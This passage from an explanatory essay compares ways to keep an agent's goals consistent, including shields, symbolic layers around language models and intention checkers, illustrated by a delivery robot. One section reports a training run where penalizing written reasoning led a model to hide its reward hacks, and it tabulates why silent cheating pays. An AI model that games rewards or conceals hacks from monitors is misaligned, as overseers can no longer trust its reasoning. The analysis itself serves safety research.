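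*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to keep a temporal-logic constraint satisfied at a chosen rate, even while the agent is learning. The agent switches between a policy for satisfying the constraint and one for pursuing reward, and decides how often to use each based on earlier trials. Suppose B should arrive in 80% of rounds, the constraint policy delivers it 95% of the time, and the reward policy happens to deliver it 35% of the time. If the robot picks a policy at the start of each round, it needs the constraint policy in 75% of rounds, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8. If the constraint policy delivered B only 70% of the time, switching between the two could not reach 80%.

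### Blocking actions before the robot takes them

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces a policy's action when the action would break a stated constraint. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. The shield requires no information about the policy's network, because it checks each proposed action against its own model of the environment.

Suppose A's office is 10 units of charge from the mailroom and B's is 20 units away in the opposite direction. Including the trip back, delivering A takes the usual 20 units and delivering B takes 40. The robot has committed to B, and its shield's only rule is that an action must leave enough charge to deliver B. But the network proposes going to A's office, in steps of 5 units.

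| Proposed step | Charge afterwards | Charge then needed for B | Shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First step towards A | 45 | 45 | allows it |
| Second step towards A | 40 | 50 | blocks it |
| Step back to the mailroom instead | 40 | 40 | allows it |

If the model is right, the robot can never use up the charge it needs for B. It also always has an allowed move, because each step along the route to B that uses the least charge reduces the remaining charge and the charge still needed by the same amount.

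This guarantees only that B can still be delivered. The robot could wait in the mailroom for the rest of the day without breaking the rule. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) uses a similar device from control theory, called a supervisor, which can disable an action, such as starting the dryer before the washer, but cannot force anything to happen. A deadline partly solves the waiting problem. If B must arrive by noon, the shield can also block waiting once the time left equals the time the trip takes, which leaves only moves that deliver B. Events outside the robot's control, such as a recipient leaving early, can still make the delivery fail.

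Separate shields can each protect one commitment correctly but together prevent the robot from fulfilling any. If the robot commits to delivering both parcels and has a shield for each, both shields let it leave the mailroom, since 50 units is enough for either delivery. On the way to A's office, B's shield blocks the second step, as in the table. On the way to B's office, A's shield blocks the fourth step, which would leave 30 units when returning and delivering A would take 40. The robot cannot reach either office, so it delivers nothing, although it could have delivered one parcel. A single shield for both commitments calculates that the whole trip takes 60 units and can reject the second commitment before the robot moves.

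The shield's decisions are reliable only if its model is accurate. Suppose the gauge reads 50 units but the battery holds 42, which is still enough to reach B. The shield allows the first step towards A because its model predicts that 45 units will remain. But only 37 remain and reaching B now takes 45, so the robot runs out 8 units short. If the battery instead holds 70, the shield blocks a trip to A even though the robot could deliver both parcels. A safety margin of 8 units would prevent the first mistake but make unnecessary refusals more common.

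Constraints imposed during training have the same weakness. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) argues that a policy that meets its constraints in the training environment can still break them in use after fairly ordinary changes. Its method therefore also trains policies on altered versions of the environment. For the robot, these might include an old battery or a carpet that makes each trip use more energy. This training protects the robot only against changes that resemble the ones it was trained on.

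### A symbolic program around the learned part

A designer can also keep the goals in a symbolic program and use learned components for everything else, so that the program can run the same joint checks as a symbolic agent. Few systems have done this. Agiollo and Omicini found 62 papers that used machine learning for planning in BDI-like agents, 51 of them to generate plans. Only three used it to filter intentions, the step at which an agent should reject goals it cannot achieve, and none used it to generate options. They looked at only the first five pages of results for each search, so they may have missed some work.

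In all three papers on filtering, a neural network does the filtering implicitly. In DECKARD, a language model breaks a goal into subgoals, and the agent tests and refines them through reinforcement learning. The other two papers describe agents that hold their beliefs and intentions partly or wholly in ordinary language. Agiollo and Omicini object that nobody can validate intentions that exist only inside a network, and that a purely learned filter may hallucinate or fail in unfamiliar situations.

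They suggest representing desires as vectors and looking for conflicts by measuring the distances between them. This could quickly find goals worth checking, but it would not detect the conflict between A and B, because the descriptions of the two deliveries, and so their vectors, stay the same whether the battery holds 50 units or 70. Their other suggestion, to let a learned model propose options and have a symbolic program check them, seems much better.

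Whether a combined system can enforce consistency depends on which part chooses the intentions. Published descriptions of ChatBDI, which adds a language model to agents written in Jason, differ on this point. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes the language model as the reasoning engine that updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes it as an interface between people and BDI agents, and Agiollo and Omicini likewise report that the choice of plans is purely symbolic. The program can reject an incompatible goal if the language model only translates, but it needs a separate check afterwards if the model selects the intentions.

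*astra-langchain4j* lets programs in the BDI language ASTRA call a language model. The programmer decides when to call the model and how to use its answer, so the program could check a proposed goal before adopting it, but the programmer doesn't have to add this check. The paper reports that little work has been done on connecting language models to toolkits of this kind, and that a similar extension planned for the JadexV platform did not yet exist.

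Another approach is to check whole plans. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes VeriPlan, which pairs a plan-writing language model with a model checker, a program that tests whether a plan can violate a formal specification. The weak point is the translation into formal terms. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports results on the Planetarium benchmark, where language models translated planning problems into PDDL, the standard input language for planning software. The models mostly wrote valid PDDL, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it described the right problem. Planetarium dates from 2024, so current models may do much better. Still, if the translation is wrong, a checker can approve two deliveries that cannot both be made, even though its proof is correct.

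Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026), in *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, built a small system that checks intentions from several agents before any agent acts. A language model, restricted to a fixed vocabulary, turns each stated goal into a record of the goal, a general strategy, the requirements and the context. Deterministic code then compares the new intention with all the active ones.

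In one test, a production scheduler had the goal of running a batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that would draw about 92% of a plant's peak load. An energy manager had the goal of keeping the load below 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. The system detected the conflict as soon as the second agent registered its goal. It reported that the batch would exceed the limit by 12 percentage points and suggested delaying it until 17:00 or reducing its demand. In a simulation, delaying the batch kept the load under the limit.

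This does check two goals together, and it sensibly never leaves a language model to decide whether goals conflict. But it was tested in a single scenario, with a simulated plant and an obvious conflict. Markaj and colleagues also describe conflicts as being between two intentions. If the code compared three batches that each draw 30% with the limit one at a time, all three would pass, although together they would draw 90%. To catch this, the code would have to add up all the loads.

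The system also gives advice without enforcing it. A person or the agent that owns the goal can reject the suggestion, and the batch then runs. Markaj and colleagues chose this to keep an unpredictable language model away from safety-critical control. They leave comparing an agent's declared intentions with its actions to later work.

### Penalizing what a model writes

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a designer could train them on that text, for example by penalizing a robot's language model whenever it writes that it will attempt both A and B. A training run at Google suggests what might happen.

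Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a reward hack, meaning a way to score well without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

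- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. The 61% refers only to how often the terms appeared. The share of hacks that the model discussed openly fell less, but still substantially, from 88.8% to 63.6%.

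A simple example shows why a penalty on the text can have this effect. Suppose the robot earns 1 when a parcel's label is scanned at its destination, and can cheat by scanning a copy of the label in the mailroom. Honest deliveries sometimes fail, so they earn 0.8 on average. Compare a penalty of 0.5 for writing about the trick with the same penalty for using it:

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty on the text | Penalty on the trick |
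| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivers honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cheats and says so | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and does not say so | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If training penalizes the text the model writes, silent cheating earns the most reward, so training favours it. Penalizing the trick itself makes honest delivery earn the most, but this requires a way to detect the trick that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help find such effects before they become large.

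Similarly, a model that loses reward for listing incompatible goals can stop listing one of them and still pursue it. The designer then has a consistent list that reveals less about the model's goals than the inconsistent one did. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Text can constrain behaviour when other software acts on it. If a robot can move only by carrying out a written queue of deliveries, deleting delivery B from the queue prevents it, whereas deleting B from a paragraph of reasoning may not change what the robot does. A designer can also compare the text with the agent's actions. *Empty Commitments* (2026) does this for promises by checking whether the agent called a tool that would make it possible to keep the promise. It does not check the details of the call, so an agent that promises a reminder for Friday and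 sets one for Monday would pass. An agent that promises two incompatible deliveries and books both would also pass, because each promise has a matching call.

### What each method enforces

The table compares the methods by whether they prevent the robot from pursuing impossible goals, or only from acting in certain ways.

| Method | Individual consistency | Joint consistency | Safe behaviour | Main assumption |
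| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multipliers | no | no, though averages can meet compatible thresholds | on average, after training | training settles, and use resembles training |
| Lexicographic ordering | no | no, but the ranking decides conflicts | as safe as the robot can learn to be | suitable tolerance |
| Reward machine | no | only with a separate feasibility test | only if the task includes it | correct detection of events |
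| Shield | keeps each goal achievable | only if one shield covers all commitments | yes | correct model |
| Symbolic layer | yes, if it checks each goal | yes, if it checks them together | only if the agent cannot bypass it | faithful translation of goals |
| Penalty on written reasoning | no | no | no | that the text reflects the goals, which the penalty itself undermines |

Only the symbolic layer works on goals directly, and only on the goals in its own records. The network underneath may still steer towards something else, so a designer might add a shield. If the symbolic layer rejects B and the shield reserves enough charge to deliver A, the network cannot use up that charge, even if it keeps proposing the trip to B's office. However, the robot delivers A only if the network turns towards A's office or the shield enforces a deadline that rules out every other move.

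The symbolic layer and the shield give less protection than they seem to if they rely on the same battery gauge. If the gauge reads 70 when the battery holds 50, the symbolic layer accepts both deliveries and the shield allows every step of the trip, until the robot runs out of charge on its way back from the second office. A separate estimate of the charge, such as one based on the distance travelled since the last full charge, would let the robot detect the mismatch before it sets out.
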